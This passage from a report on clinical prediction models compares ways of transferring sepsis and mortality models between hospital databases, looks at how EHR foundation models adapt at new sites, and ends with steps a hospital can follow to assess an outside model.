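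| eICU to HiRID | 16 | 0.647–0.689 | 0.720–0.767 | 0.079 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 18 | 0.627–0.665 | 0.736–0.755 | 0.102 |
| HiRID to eICU | 16 | 0.597–0.614 | 0.701–0.703 | 0.095 |

Models seemed to transfer worst to eICU, but sepsis was harder to predict there even with local training. Compared with locally trained models, the transferred models fell short by similar amounts in all four transfers, and the differences in covariates were also similar. Transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, the most similar pair, would have been a more informative comparison, but Tranchellini and colleagues left it out because they couldn't rule out that the two databases share a hospital.

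A small local dataset was enough to match the imported model. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns over time, had an AUROC of 0.567 when trained on about 1,200 HiRID stays and 0.679 when trained on 2,400, compared with 0.676 for the version imported from MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-IV, local training matched the imported model at between 2,600 and 5,100 stays. These dataset sizes are near the lower end of Londschien and colleagues' range, as might be expected when the imported models were trained on one outside database instead of several.

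The study compared direct use and purely local training with these ways of combining the two hospitals:

- **Fine-tuning** updates only the final layers of the imported network.
- **Retraining** starts from the imported network and updates every layer.
- **Fusion** trains a new network on the pooled records of both hospitals.
- **Domain adaptation** also trains on both, but adds a penalty if the network represents the two hospitals' patients differently. The penalty is either the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of representations or the difference between their covariances.

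| Local stays with outcomes | Best strategy by AUROC | What the hospital needs from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion | The model for retraining, patient records for fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation | Patient records |
| 32,000 or more | Fusion | Patient records |

With little local data, retraining and fusion beat fine-tuning and direct use by up to 14% in AUROC. With a medium amount, domain adaptation beat retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8% and gave the most consistent results. With the most data, training only on local data gave the highest normalised area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients develop sepsis. Retraining was best for convolutional networks.

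Fine-tuning did poorly throughout, although it is the usual method in the literature. One likely reason is that it leaves the early layers fixed, and those layers process the raw covariates, which differ between the databases. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers added stronger protection against overfitting when they retrained networks and not when they fine-tuned them.

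The result for large datasets is also limited to transfers from HiRID to the two American databases, because no HiRID sample was that big. HiRID supplied about 24,000 training stays, fewer than the target already had, so it could hardly have added much.

### Choosing which hospitals to add

Training on data from every available outside hospital isn't always best. Shen and colleagues found that adding hospital 443's data to the training set raised a mortality model's AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

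They then used their domain-classifier score to decide which hospitals to add. At hospital 199, logistic regression trained on local data alone had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. The paper labels both the gain and the loss "worst three", but the gain must belong to the closest three, which did best according to the preceding sentence.

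The differences are small for a test on 400 patients, and similarity may not be the cause. Hospitals 167, 300 and 458 were the three closest to both hospital 199 and hospital 443, the paper's other example, and hospitals 73 and 252 were among the three furthest from both. The closest hospitals may therefore have provided data that would help almost any hospital, whereas hospital 73, for example, had very few deaths to learn from. A better test would take two target hospitals with different neighbours and check whether each gains most from its own neighbours' data.

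The effect of adding data from other hospitals also depends on the type of model. For a recurrent neural network, adding data from even the furthest three hospitals slightly improved the AUROC at hospital 443. Accuracy can also fall for some patients when it improves overall. At hospital 199, adding data from the closest three hospitals lowered accuracy in the worst-served racial group from 0.750 to 0.500, although Shen and colleagues suspect that small numbers explain this.

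The score at least requires little data. Scores based on 100 patients correlated at 0.97 with scores based on 2,000, so a hospital could compare possible partners using small samples before negotiating for full access.

### Adapting foundation models

A foundation model lets a hospital benefit from millions of outside records without receiving any of them. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a public model that Stanford had pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients and adapted it at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They predicted eight outcomes, including death, long stays and abnormal laboratory results. The table gives the average AUROC.

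| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford encoder, unchanged, with a local final layer | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford encoder with further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the encoder with further pretraining was significantly better than boosted trees. The unchanged encoder still did surprisingly well, given that training only a final layer is close to the fine-tuning that failed in the sepsis study. The Stanford encoder had learned general patterns from far more patients than the sepsis networks, which had learned a single task. In both studies, updating the whole network worked better than updating only the end of it.

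Boosted trees still predicted long stays better at both hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.866 versus 0.839 at SickKids and 0.831 versus 0.823 in Boston. Local discharge practice may be the reason, as with the transfers between Dresden and Boston.

With further pretraining, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples per task, half of them with the outcome, to match the average AUROC of boosted trees trained on all the available examples. But collecting 64 patients with an outcome can take a long time. At SickKids, where 0.6% of patients died in hospital, it would take about 11,000 admissions to observe 64 deaths, compared with about 1,800 in Boston. Further pretraining also requires local records, though these don't need outcome labels. Guo and colleagues needed 10% of the records at SickKids and 40% in Boston to match a foundation model built entirely from local data.

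Later work also suggests that adaptation helps most when local outcomes are scarce. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV averaged an AUROC of about 0.65 when used unchanged on outside intensive care data. When adapted using 1% of the local outcomes, it reached 0.812 to 0.861 on HiRID. With 30%, it outperformed models trained from scratch on all the local data, except on eICU.

Zhang also adapted the Taiwanese encoders to a benchmark of Stanford records. When the local examples included 16 patients who developed a disease, the encoders beat the best published alternatives for all five diseases tested, but for some diseases this advantage shrank or reversed as local examples increased. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) converts records to English text so that hospitals don't need matching codes. After adaptation on all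 of a target dataset, its model performed about as well as one trained only on that dataset, so the outside data no longer helped.

Pretraining on records from more than one country can help. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), adding Taiwanese records to a US training set helped more than repeating the US records, particularly when US data were limited.

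Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used the Stanford encoder to predict length of stay for 81,371 admissions at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They trained the final predictor on Italian outcomes, and the best model explained 70.5% of the variation in the logarithm of length of stay. It probably did so largely by telling departments apart, since the median stay was 22 days in rehabilitation and two in surgery. Within rehabilitation, the encoder explained 33% of the variation, while a simple model that counted each patient's codes explained 36%. In oncology, the encoder explained 16% and the simple model 17%.

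Part of the difficulty was that Nicora and colleagues could match only 36% of Italian drug codes to the encoder's vocabulary, compared with 98% of diagnosis codes. A foundation model can therefore lose information through missing codes, as the Kansas kidney injury model did.

No one has shown how to predict from patient records whether adaptation will beat local training. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) suggests adapting a model only on patient groups that both hospitals treat, but notes that nobody has systematically studied how much overlap this would require.

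### Steps for assessing an outside model

A hospital considering an outside model could work in this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. **Check the definitions.** Find out how the developers defined the outcome, which patients they included and when the model makes its predictions. Reject a model that uses information the hospital won't have at that time.
2. **Check the inputs on live records.** Look for missing codes, wrong units and covariates that staff rarely measure. Fix these before comparing populations.
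3. **Compare the patients.** Compare the distributions of important covariates and of predicted risks with the source's, and find local patients who have no counterpart there. If the developers can share records or detailed summaries, estimate performance by weighting the source's patients.
4. **Run the model silently.** Record its predictions without showing them to staff, and wait for the outcomes. Aim for at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably 200.
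5. **Test it against those outcomes.** Measure AUROC and calibration, overall and in important groups of patients. Compare the model with a simple one trained locally.
6. **Repair it if necessary.** If the ranking is good but the risks are wrong, recalibrate. If the ranking is poor, retrain the model or replace it, depending on how much local data there is. Then choose an alert threshold and test the final version on patients who played no part in these changes.
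7. **Monitor it in use.** Track missing inputs, the number of alerts and calibration, and repeat the local test after any change in software, laboratory methods or treatment. Once staff act on the alerts, successful treatment will make some correct warnings look like false alarms, so a fall in measured accuracy needs investigation before anyone retrains the model.
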